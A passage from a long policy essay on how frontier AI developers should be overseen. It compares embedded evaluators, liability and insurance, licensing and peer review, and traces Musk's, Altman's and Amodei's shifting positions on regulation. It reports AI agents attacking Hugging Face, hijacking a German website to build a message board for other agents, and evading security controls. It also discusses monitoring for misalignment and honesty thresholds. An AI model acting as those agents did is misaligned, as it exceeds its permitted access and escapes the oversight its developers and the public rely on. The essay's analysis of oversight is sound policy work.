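| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
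| Publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic can ask to remove narrow categories such as customer data | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes |

The details of METR's access come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The details of Apollo's access come mostly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

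OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another restriction, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role looks more like consulting than oversight.

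OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is fair for a pilot, and some of the work looks valuable. Within the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities as it looks for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks, and Apollo's conclusions will take a while because its four months can't end before mid-March 2027.

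Anthropic has done much more to keep its promise, though so far only METR has the highest of its three levels of access. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares METR to government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank can't send its inspectors away and their agency can order the bank to change. METR can publish its concerns, but it can't stop a training run, and no law prevents Anthropic from ending its access.

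Embedded evaluation currently requires nothing from the government, which may appeal to founders who distrust officials. If these founders think it works, they should have little objection to a law requiring their competitors to accept it too.

### Lawsuits and insurance

People who distrust regulators find liability appealing because it doesn't require officials to predict which models will be dangerous. A court looks at the evidence after someone is harmed, and liability gives the company a reason to use its own knowledge to prevent harm. An industry would also find it harder to capture hundreds of judges and juries than one agency.

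California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, showed in November 2026 that a state can sue an AI developer without a specialised AI regulator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If he wins, other developers will have a reason to contain their agents better.

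Insurance could make liability influence developers before an accident happens. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will want to inspect a developer before selling it a policy, and will charge more if the safeguards are poor. Unlike an auditor paid by the company it audits, an insurer loses money if it is too lenient.

Both mechanisms fail when the harm is larger than anyone can pay for. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the whole risk, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost. An insurer has the same problem because it pays nothing above the policy limit. If humanity went extinct, no court would be left to award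 damages.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested charging companies for near misses as a partial answer. If we expect about a hundred smaller accidents for each catastrophe of the same kind, a court could add a hundredth of the catastrophe's cost to the damages for each accident. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. But courts would have to change how they award punitive damages, and the method fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

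The nuclear industry also had this problem. Private insurers would cover only part of the damage from a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability. Congress did not rely on insurance alone, since reactors still needed a licence.

### Matching the mechanism to the worry

A mechanism that gives officials less power does more to address the fear that they will abuse it, but it can do less about a developer that ignores a danger.

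| Mechanism | Officials know too little | Industry captures the overseer | Officials abuse their power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow licensing | Partly: it can use outside auditors, but officials make the decision | Partly: the remit is narrow, but a licence can keep out rivals | Only if companies can appeal to a court |
| Government testing without approval | Yes, if the government hires experts | Mostly: there is no licence to keep out rivals | Yes: officials can't block a release |
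| Ball's opt-in certification | Yes: private experts set the standards | No: developers can choose a lenient body | Mostly: developers can stay out |
| Regulatory markets | Partly: officials still have to measure rare dangers | Partly: the government can remove lenient regulators, if it catches them | Partly: officials act mainly through private regulators |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes: private auditors do the work | Partly: pay can't depend on results, but companies choose the auditor | Yes: no developer has to hire an auditor |
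| Embedded evaluators, without a law | Yes: officials have no role | No: the company chooses the evaluator and its access | Yes: officials have no role |
| Liability and insurance | Yes for ordinary harms, no for extinction | Mostly: many separate courts decide | Mostly: officials have to prove their case to a judge |

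## What does Elon Musk's record show?

Elon Musk has warned about AI catastrophe since 2014, but he has called for less government oversight since founding his own AI company. In 2017 he wanted regulators who could make every developer pause. By 2026 he wanted developers to inspect each other's models, and the government to act only if a developer ignored a serious problem. Because his interests changed over the same period, his record is a useful case for the five tests of whether a position is principled.

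### An exception for AI

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, Musk guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that it needed some regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international, as Live Science's *Elon Musk* reported. Three months later he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research, and in December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit.

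He went further in July 2017, when he told the governors of the American states that "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation, it's too late", according to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk’*. He said companies couldn't solve the problem themselves because if one paused, its shareholders would ask why a competitor was developing AI faster. Regulators therefore had to make "all the teams in the game" pause together. This is the reasoning of the two-company game, and Musk offered it more than five years before he founded xAI.

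AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017) reports that at the same meeting he asked governors to lift the laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. This request for less regulation served Tesla, but it doesn't conflict with what he said about AI, since a law that protects car dealers doesn't prevent a catastrophe.

At the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2018, Musk said he was "not normally an advocate of regulation and oversight" and thought governments should generally minimise both, but he made an exception for AI because it was "a very serious danger to the public", MedCity News reported. He wanted a public body to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely. The exception was narrow, since according to Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018), he thought current AI threatened no more than a few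 jobs and only superintelligence endangered civilisation.

This position is coherent, and even a believer in a minimal state could accept it. But Musk was vague about the rules. Fortune (2017) reported his view that the government should first gain insight into AI and then decide what was appropriate. His early statements also did little harm to his own interests, since he ran no frontier developer and Google had the most to lose from a pause.

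### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

Musk founded xAI shortly before he signed the letter that asked other laboratories to pause. By late February 2023 he was trying to recruit researchers for a rival to OpenAI, and on 9 March he incorporated the company in Nevada. The Future of Life Institute published the letter on 22 March. The press discovered the Nevada filing in April, and Musk announced xAI in July.

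The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop soon.

A six-month pause from late March would have ended in late September. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November, and by the company's own figures it was weaker than GPT-4. So xAI could have spent the pause hiring staff, buying chips and training Grok without breaking the terms, while OpenAI would have had to wait to train a model stronger than GPT-4.

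That is the best evidence that Musk wanted to hamper a rival. But he had described the same proposal to the governors in 2017, when he had no such company, and many academics with nothing to gain also signed the letter. Musk later said that he had expected the letter to achieve nothing and wanted to put his recommendation on record. If so, he can't have been counting on it to hold OpenAI back, but we also can't infer much from his signature about what he would give up for safety.

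Later in 2023 Musk began to ask for a "referee". At the British government's AI summit that November, he described it as an independent body that would watch the leading companies and sound the alarm if it had concerns. This referee would be weaker than the regulators he wanted in 2017, because it couldn't make anyone pause.

### Why did Musk support SB 1047?

Musk's support for California's SB 1047 is the strongest evidence that his exception for AI is sincere. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut the models down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents, and the state could have sued developers that broke the rules. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

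On 26 August, two days before the state assembly voted, Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. The bill was a specific law with penalties and had a real chance of passing.

The bill would also have bound xAI, which was then preparing to train its next model on about 100,000 chips in Memphis, at a cost far above the threshold for coverage. Moving the company to Texas wouldn't have exempted it, because the bill covered developers that did business in California, wherever they were based.

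Musk had a motive to embarrass his competitors, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 and he was suing OpenAI at the time. But supporting the bill was an odd way to hurt them, because xAI probably had more to change than they did. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already published safety frameworks, and xAI had not. Musk also broke with political allies such as the investor Marc Andreessen, a fellow supporter of Donald Trump whose firm campaigned hard against the bill.

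The endorsement may mean less than it seems to. Compliance would have cost little compared with the chips, and Musk may have suspected that Newsom would veto the bill. His hesitant post was also much less than a lobbying campaign, and he doesn't appear to have given a comparable endorsement to SB 53, the lighter law that California passed the following year. Still, a purely strategic founder could more easily have said nothing.

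### Shrinking the government

From January to May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's project to cut federal spending and staff. In early February he said that regulations should be "default gone", because the government could always restore any it turned out to need. That approach makes sense for rules about mistakes we can recover from, but it is the opposite of what he had told the governors about AI.

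In the same month, Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20%, and Pillay reports that he expected an AI smarter than all humans combined by around 2029 or 2030. Someone who believed both had good reason to want officials who understood AI in place soon.

The government already tested frontier models through the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In February 2025 the press reported that the agency expected to dismiss about 500 recently hired staff, which alarmed safety researchers because the institute was barely a year old. The agency seems to have dismissed far fewer people. The administration kept the institute and in June renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

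There is no public evidence that Musk singled the institute out, so it would be unfair to say he attacked AI oversight, but there is also no sign that he used his unusual influence to protect or expand the institute. DOGE also cut staff who assessed self-driving cars at a federal road safety agency that was investigating Tesla. This was a clear conflict of interest, though self-driving cars don't threaten extinction.

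Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026 that he had got carried away with DOGE, according to *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (Stan, 2026). He concluded from it that the government can't cut its deficit, which is a judgement about the budget and not about AI.

### Which rules has xAI resisted?

xAI has mostly fought rules that have little to do with catastrophe. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that this would expose trade secrets. In 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring.

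xAI made a similar distinction in Europe. In July 2025 it signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It rejected the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, which it considered harmful to innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta signed none of it.

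We should expect the lawsuits and the partial signature from someone who dislikes regulation but makes an exception for serious danger, but also from a company that wants to keep its data secret and avoid copyright claims. They therefore don't help us much in choosing between the two explanations. The lawsuits do count against the idea that Musk uses regulation to hamper rivals, because winning either one would free OpenAI from the same law.

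xAI's own safety framework is a better test of his fear, because the framework deals with catastrophe and no official had any say in it. xAI promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one by February 2025. It produced only a draft by then, which applied to unspecified future models, and it missed its own deadline in May for the final version. In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model so far, without a safety report. The report and the finished framework both came out in August.

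The framework was also lenient about loss of control. One condition for release was that a model lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Measuring honesty is reasonable, and other companies' frameworks have weaknesses too, but distrust of the state can't explain why xAI was late or set such a generous limit.

### Review by rivals instead of officials

In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, Musk proposed that AI companies inspect each other's models. La Nouvelle Tribune's *les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026) describes how this would work:

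1. Each company gives its rivals access to a model before release.
2. The rivals run their own tests on it, especially for deception and for help with biological or nuclear weapons.
3. If the developer doesn't fix a problem they find, they can make it public.
4. The government intervenes only if a company ignores serious warnings.

Musk wanted rival labs to start reviewing frontier AI models immediately, with each review taking a week or two, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Musk thought it "quite difficult" for an official without deep technical knowledge to judge whether a company should release a model.

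The plan has an advantage over using auditors whom developers choose and pay, because rival laboratories gain from finding faults and have the staff and tools to look for them.

Those incentives could fail in other ways. A rival may exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor. Companies may also go easy on each other, because a laboratory that publishes a damaging report will soon have its own model under review. Rivals would also see each other's unreleased products, and a company behind the leaders would learn more from their products than they would learn from its own.

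The timing is a more basic problem. A review before release, like a licence to release models, could come too late to stop accidents in internal testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Two weeks is also a short time to look for deception.

Musk's complaint about officials is also hard to reconcile with his earlier view. Officials understood AI no better in 2017, when he wanted them to act before anything went wrong. Under the 2026 plan, they would act only after a company had failed to respond to a warning, even though he had told the governors that reactive regulation comes too late. He has a fair point that six months is a long time in AI, which is a good reason for companies to start without waiting for a law, but it doesn't justify keeping the law as a last resort.

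He repeated the proposal in mid-September at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles, where he said that "three or four" leading Chinese companies should take part, according to EFE's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he compared the plan to the American film industry's self-regulation and admitted that nobody could impose it on China. The comparison isn't reassuring, because an AI catastrophe may not be as easy to correct as a film's age rating.

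Musk could have tested his idea on a small scale without any new agreement. Six large developers already share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though they don't share unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that xAI was not a member in July 2026.

### What did "Dario is right" mean?

Musk's best-known endorsement of restraint in 2026 came on 12 September, when he posted "Dario is right" in response to Dario Amodei's call for slower progress. Nautilus reported that Amodei had also said the most effective way to slow progress was to regulate every American frontier developer, with mandatory transparency and outside audits.

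The Chinese report *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻, 2026) says Musk later clarified that he agreed with Amodei about the danger, but not with the whole plan for a slowdown and regulation. No other report of this clarification has turned up, but it fits what he said at the All-In Summit a few days later, when he asked for review by competitors rather than a new regulator.

It also fits what he had said two weeks before at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. He argued there that new technologies should be "default legal" and that heavy regulation favours established companies over start-ups, according to SmokingJoe (2026), in *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots*. That summary is a web forum post and so a poor source, but Knudsen (2026), in *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer*, also reports that Musk criticised Europe's AI rules for slowing development, despite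 his earlier warnings about the technology.

At the summit, Musk mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for telling the public that their models might destroy humanity while they sought investors, which he compared to four-dimensional chess. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to him, since xAI raised billions of dollars while he put the risk at 20%.

Musk signed the White House Accord on 29 September. He told reporters that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", and that this was better than grading their own (*Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*, The Korea Times). That describes his own proposal better than the Accord, which doesn't require companies to let rivals test their models. We can infer little about his motives from his signature, because the Accord has no penalties and "seeks to sidestep new government rules" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs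 independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

### Why he builds what he fears

In October 2026, Isaacson asked Musk how he could call for a pause on AI and then build it. Musk answered that the danger was still real but that no individual could stop the race. He said he could either watch or take part, and that taking part gave him some chance of steering AI in a better direction, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

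He also doubted that people could keep control of a machine vastly more intelligent than they are. He hoped to train AI to seek the truth and be curious about the universe, so that it would find humanity worth preserving. If he believes this, he has good reason to care more about how xAI trains Grok than about rules designed to keep humans in charge.

But it's a weak reason to leave governments out, since Musk had told the governors in 2017 that regulators could do what no company could do alone. If the outcome depends on what developers teach their models, an outside check on that training matters even more.

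Musk has had plenty of political influence. He spent more than $400 million on Republicans allied with Trump in the November 2026 elections, according to AP's *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand* (2026). That is at least forty times his 2015 gift for safety research, and there is no sign that he asked for an AI safety law in return. After the Democrats won, he said he felt "pretty foolish" about the money and was "not MAGA".

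The L.A. Times opinion column *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) concludes from this reversal that the owners of AI companies are loyal only to their own interests. That conclusion is too hasty on AI, because Musk has described the danger in much the same way under three presidents. It's hard to find any position in his reply to a Democratic lawmaker who demanded a pause and a ban on superintelligence. He wrote, "It's a Brave New World", as Rediff's *Brave new world* reported.

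He also has a newer financial interest in a competitor's success. According to Adevărul's *Elon Musk afirmă că nu mai este adeptul mișcării MAGA*, Anthropic rents computing capacity from him, and in November he praised the people he had met there. If Anthropic developed AI more slowly, it might need less of that capacity.

### Three readings of the record

There are three plausible ways to read all this. Musk may be making a consistent exception for AI, he may be using regulation to hold back rivals, or he may sincerely fear AI without letting the fear govern much of what he does. Four of the five tests apply to each position separately:

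| Position | Same reason for rivals and himself? | Binds him? | Costs him? | Names a specific rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a regulator, 2017–2018 | Yes | Hardly: he ran no frontier developer | Little | No |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes | Not in practice: xAI had no model near the limit | No, and it might have helped xAI | Yes, but with little chance |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, modestly | Yes |
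| Safety chapter of the EU code, July 2025 | Yes | Partly: the AI Act applies anyway | Little | Yes |
| Review by rivals, 2026 | Yes | Only if the companies agree | Unclear: xAI would show its models and see others' | Partly: no penalty |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Yes | On paper | Little | Partly: each company sets the details |

Musk continues to believe AI is dangerous, but he no longer demands a public body with power over developers. He was still calling for one in August 2024, when xAI was more than a year old, so owning an AI company did not immediately change his position. His demand faded after he joined the Trump administration and as xAI became a serious competitor. We can't tell which of these mattered more, or whether he lost faith in officials after working with them.

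The idea that Musk opposes regulation except where AI could cause a catastrophe explains his support for SB 1047, the lawsuits against states and the decision to sign only part of the EU's AI code. It doesn't explain his position in 2026 well, because he now wants to limit the government's role even in preventing a catastrophe.

A wish to hold back rivals fits the timing of the pause letter, and Musk's fight with OpenAI makes that motive more believable. He sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid to take control of it. OpenAI also published old emails in which he had suggested attaching it to Tesla. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether his complaint was sincere. But a wish to hold back rivals doesn't explain his support for SB 1047, which would have burdened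 xAI at least as much as its competitors.

The view that Musk fears AI but rarely acts on that fear fits more of his record than either alternative. It explains the late and lenient framework, the months at DOGE with no visible effort to strengthen AI oversight, and the donations to candidates without any known request for safety rules. This evidence is weaker than the list suggests, because it consists mostly of things Musk apparently didn't do, and he may have done some of them in private.

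In November 2026, Newsom released a report that recommended baseline safety standards with outside monitoring and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, according to the L.A. Times column. If legislators turn it into a bill, Musk may soon have another chance to endorse a law that would bind him, as he did with SB 1047, but xAI would have much more to lose this time.

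## What became of the laboratory chiefs' calls for oversight in 2023?

Altman and Amodei both asked the Senate in 2023 for binding rules on the most powerful models, and both were asking for them again by September 2026. In between, Altman opposed the main thing he had requested. Amodei retreated less, to supporting disclosure laws, and his later demands were more detailed. To separate real reversals from changes of emphasis, we need to know what each man wanted at each step, especially whether he wanted the state to be able to stop a model against its developer's wishes.

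### Altman asks for a licence

Altman testified on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. He proposed licences for the most capable models and said new rules should spare small companies and open-source developers. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

The companies weren't all asking for the same kind of oversight, though. IBM sold AI to businesses but wasn't competing to build the largest models. Its witness saw no need for a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Each company wanted the system that suited it better, but that doesn't show that either was insincere.

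In Europe, however, OpenAI had lobbied for looser rules. In June 2023 *TIME* published documents showing that the company had urged European officials the year before not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" in themselves, a label that would have brought heavy duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI argued that the risk depends on how a model is used. The draft that the European Parliament adopted that month left such models out of the high-risk class and gave them lighter duties of their own. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so we can't tell how much OpenAI's effort mattered.

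Sam Altman told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

These positions are compatible. GPT-3 was far from capable of causing a catastrophe, and Altman wanted licences only above a level of capability that no model had clearly reached. But the European rule was close to adoption and covered products OpenAI already sold, while the American licence had not been put into a bill.

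On 13 September 2023, Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and other technology leaders attended a closed Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, who organised it, asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone present raised a hand. They didn't agree on any particular rule, and such a vague call for regulation is almost no evidence of whether they were sincere.

### From a licence to "disastrous"

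The first serious test of these calls was California's SB 1047. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and could drive talented people out of California. He thought rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained publicly that Altman had called for regulation and then opposed it when an actual bill was proposed.

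Their complaint is mostly fair, although this wasn't quite a reversal. Altman had asked for a federal agency, and a company can reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. But SB 1047 was much lighter than his proposal, since it required no licence. Someone who thinks developers should need permission to build a powerful model shouldn't find it excessive to make them follow a written safety plan. OpenAI did endorse federal legislation that summer, including a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, but that bill wouldn't have required developers to do anything.

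Altman reversed his position on 8 May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He wanted a light federal framework in place of differing state laws.

His 2025 remark is hard to reconcile with his 2023 call for licensing the most capable models, since a licence is a form of prior approval. He did not ask for an exception for those models in 2025, which suggests he didn't have only ordinary products in mind. Nor was the remark a slip, since he was still urging lawmakers to reject an approval requirement in June 2026.

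### What OpenAI requested in September 2026

OpenAI changed direction again on 9 September 2026, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI development accelerated by AI "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists what the company wanted the law to require:

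- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity
- incident reporting
- monitoring of models for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what their developers intend)
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- evaluations of alignment that act as "gates" before deployment

The gates matter most because they could let a bad evaluation result block a release, which Altman had opposed in June. Their effect depends on who judges the results. If the developer both runs the evaluation and judges the result, it has promised little more than it did in its own safety framework. If an official or a licensed outsider decides, the gate amounts to prior approval. OpenAI left Congress to decide what authority the evaluators would have.

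The request for written notice came just after an incident at OpenAI that showed why a law might be needed. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a message board for other agents. Company officials had known for weeks and had not told the public.

OpenAI also changed its view of state laws. It backed four California bills, including two on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. It admitted that it hadn't endorsed some of them before and attributed the change to the "recent jump in capabilities". It promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", in which states build a shared standard that Congress can later adopt. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI had already pushed to toughen SB 53, a California law that it originally opposed. The company had therefore dropped its main objection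 to SB 1047, that states should leave frontier models to Washington.

The request has two weaknesses as evidence of sincerity. It named no federal bill, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out, and the proposed law would cover only a small group of frontier laboratories, leaving out start-ups and independent researchers. That limit makes sense for catastrophic risk, but also makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of trying to crush small competitors.

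OpenAI has since answered the first objection, at least partly. It supports Obernolte and Trahan's bill to license private verification bodies, the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers submit their models to outside review, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

In return, the bill offered the industry some relief from state regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the version introduced in July would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive. A company that mainly wanted to escape state regulation would have good reason to support the July version and lose interest in the November one. If OpenAI continues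 to support the bill after this change, that will be much better evidence that it supports oversight on principle.

### A limit on superintelligence

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published a more surprising proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people should limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" because even an AI that shares human values could escape control if people can't understand it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman posted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", since he loves technological acceleration.

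Under the proposal's two principles, the limit would rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before crossing each threshold. The developer would start with evidence that people can still monitor what its models are doing. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same.

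OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability of one in ten (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means a better model. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own figures over time, even though competitors could learn from them.

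Perplexity is a poor basis for a shared limit unless the laboratories measure it in the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that it is hard to compare across laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Thresholds based on training computation have already missed these improvements too. OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people, who are worse than language models at guessing the next word but still better at some other tasks.

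Altman and Brockman also give governments no specific role, which is a larger gap. They want laboratories to agree on common standards, but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. In their 2023 post with Sutskever, they were more willing to involve the public and argued that the limits and goals of such systems should be set democratically, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes. Altman still says that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but the essay doesn't explain how society would make that decision.

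Altman asked for less government involvement in the most dangerous systems in November 2026 than he had in May 2023. He may have been adding to the September request, which OpenAI hasn't withdrawn, but the new idea is a voluntary commitment until it becomes law.

### Amodei in 2023 and 2024

Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. He asked for a testing and auditing system that would require new models to pass safety tests during development and before release. He also wanted more money for the government's measurement scientists, because reliable tests didn't yet exist.

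He therefore asked early on for something close to what he wants now. His later explanation, that detailed laws would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, fits his worry about immature tests, but he leaves out that he had proposed mandatory tests.

His company was more cautious when California drafted a law. In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended it. It wanted them to drop a planned state agency and most penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, and to rely instead on the threat of lawsuits after a catastrophe. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but it added that it wasn't certain of this and did not endorse the bill.

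Anthropic's request that California give up most of its power to act early was a real retreat from the calls for oversight in 2023. If a company must pass a test before release, someone has to be able to act when it fails. Anthropic had a respectable reason, since officials might enforce the wrong precautions while the science was young. But lawsuits after the event are the weakest protection against extinction, as Amodei must have known.

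Anthropic still helped the bill more than OpenAI, Google or Meta, which opposed it. Anthropic's letter falls somewhere between supporting a costly bill and saying nothing, on the scale of the invented example about endorsements.

### Defending the states

In June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. He wrote in the *New York Times* that it was too blunt and suggested a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies and test results. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

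He gave up more with that position than with the letter about SB 1047. OpenAI and Google had asked the administration for relief from state laws, which would have benefited Anthropic too. The White House also opposed his position. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI did not.

SB 53 required little new from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and reports on its models. The law mostly made it continue and made its competitors do the same. Even that may overstate the law's effect, because a company can meet a disclosure law with one document and make its real decisions under another. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

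### Is Anthropic seeking regulatory capture?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the most prominent attack on these efforts. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it spares the start-ups Sacks was worried about. He also argued that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. The company had always wanted a uniform federal standard, he said, and backed state law only because Congress hadn't acted.

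The reply is a good answer to the charge about start-ups. Sacks also came from venture capital, which profits when start-ups avoid regulation, so his accusation deserves as much scrutiny as Anthropic's request.

It works less well against the charge that Anthropic wants rules that trouble its large competitors, since SB 53 burdened Anthropic so little. But Google, Meta and OpenAI could also easily publish a few documents, so SB 53 would be close to useless as a barrier to competition.

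Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are a harder test of Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because they would impose serious costs. If Amodei wanted capture, we would expect him to ask for a national law that replaces state laws and protects compliant companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes him rejecting both. Amodei wants a federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he writes that complying with the law shouldn't shield a company from liability. Both terms would inconvenience an established developer, which is good evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's charge.

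### From disclosure to a power to halt

Amodei said in September that he wanted slower progress because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, including at Anthropic, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

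He also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. He wrote that in 2023 it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were too weak to act coherently on their own, so studying them to solve future alignment problems was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought researchers could now learn a lot from models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

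This is a good argument, but it's more convincing about technical research than about law. Since 2023, governments could have hired experts, built testing centres and agreed on powers without a capable model to study. If Amodei is right about the pace, they now have much less time to do so.

The November essay went further on the role of the state. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

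1. Developers would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
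4. After building a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait.
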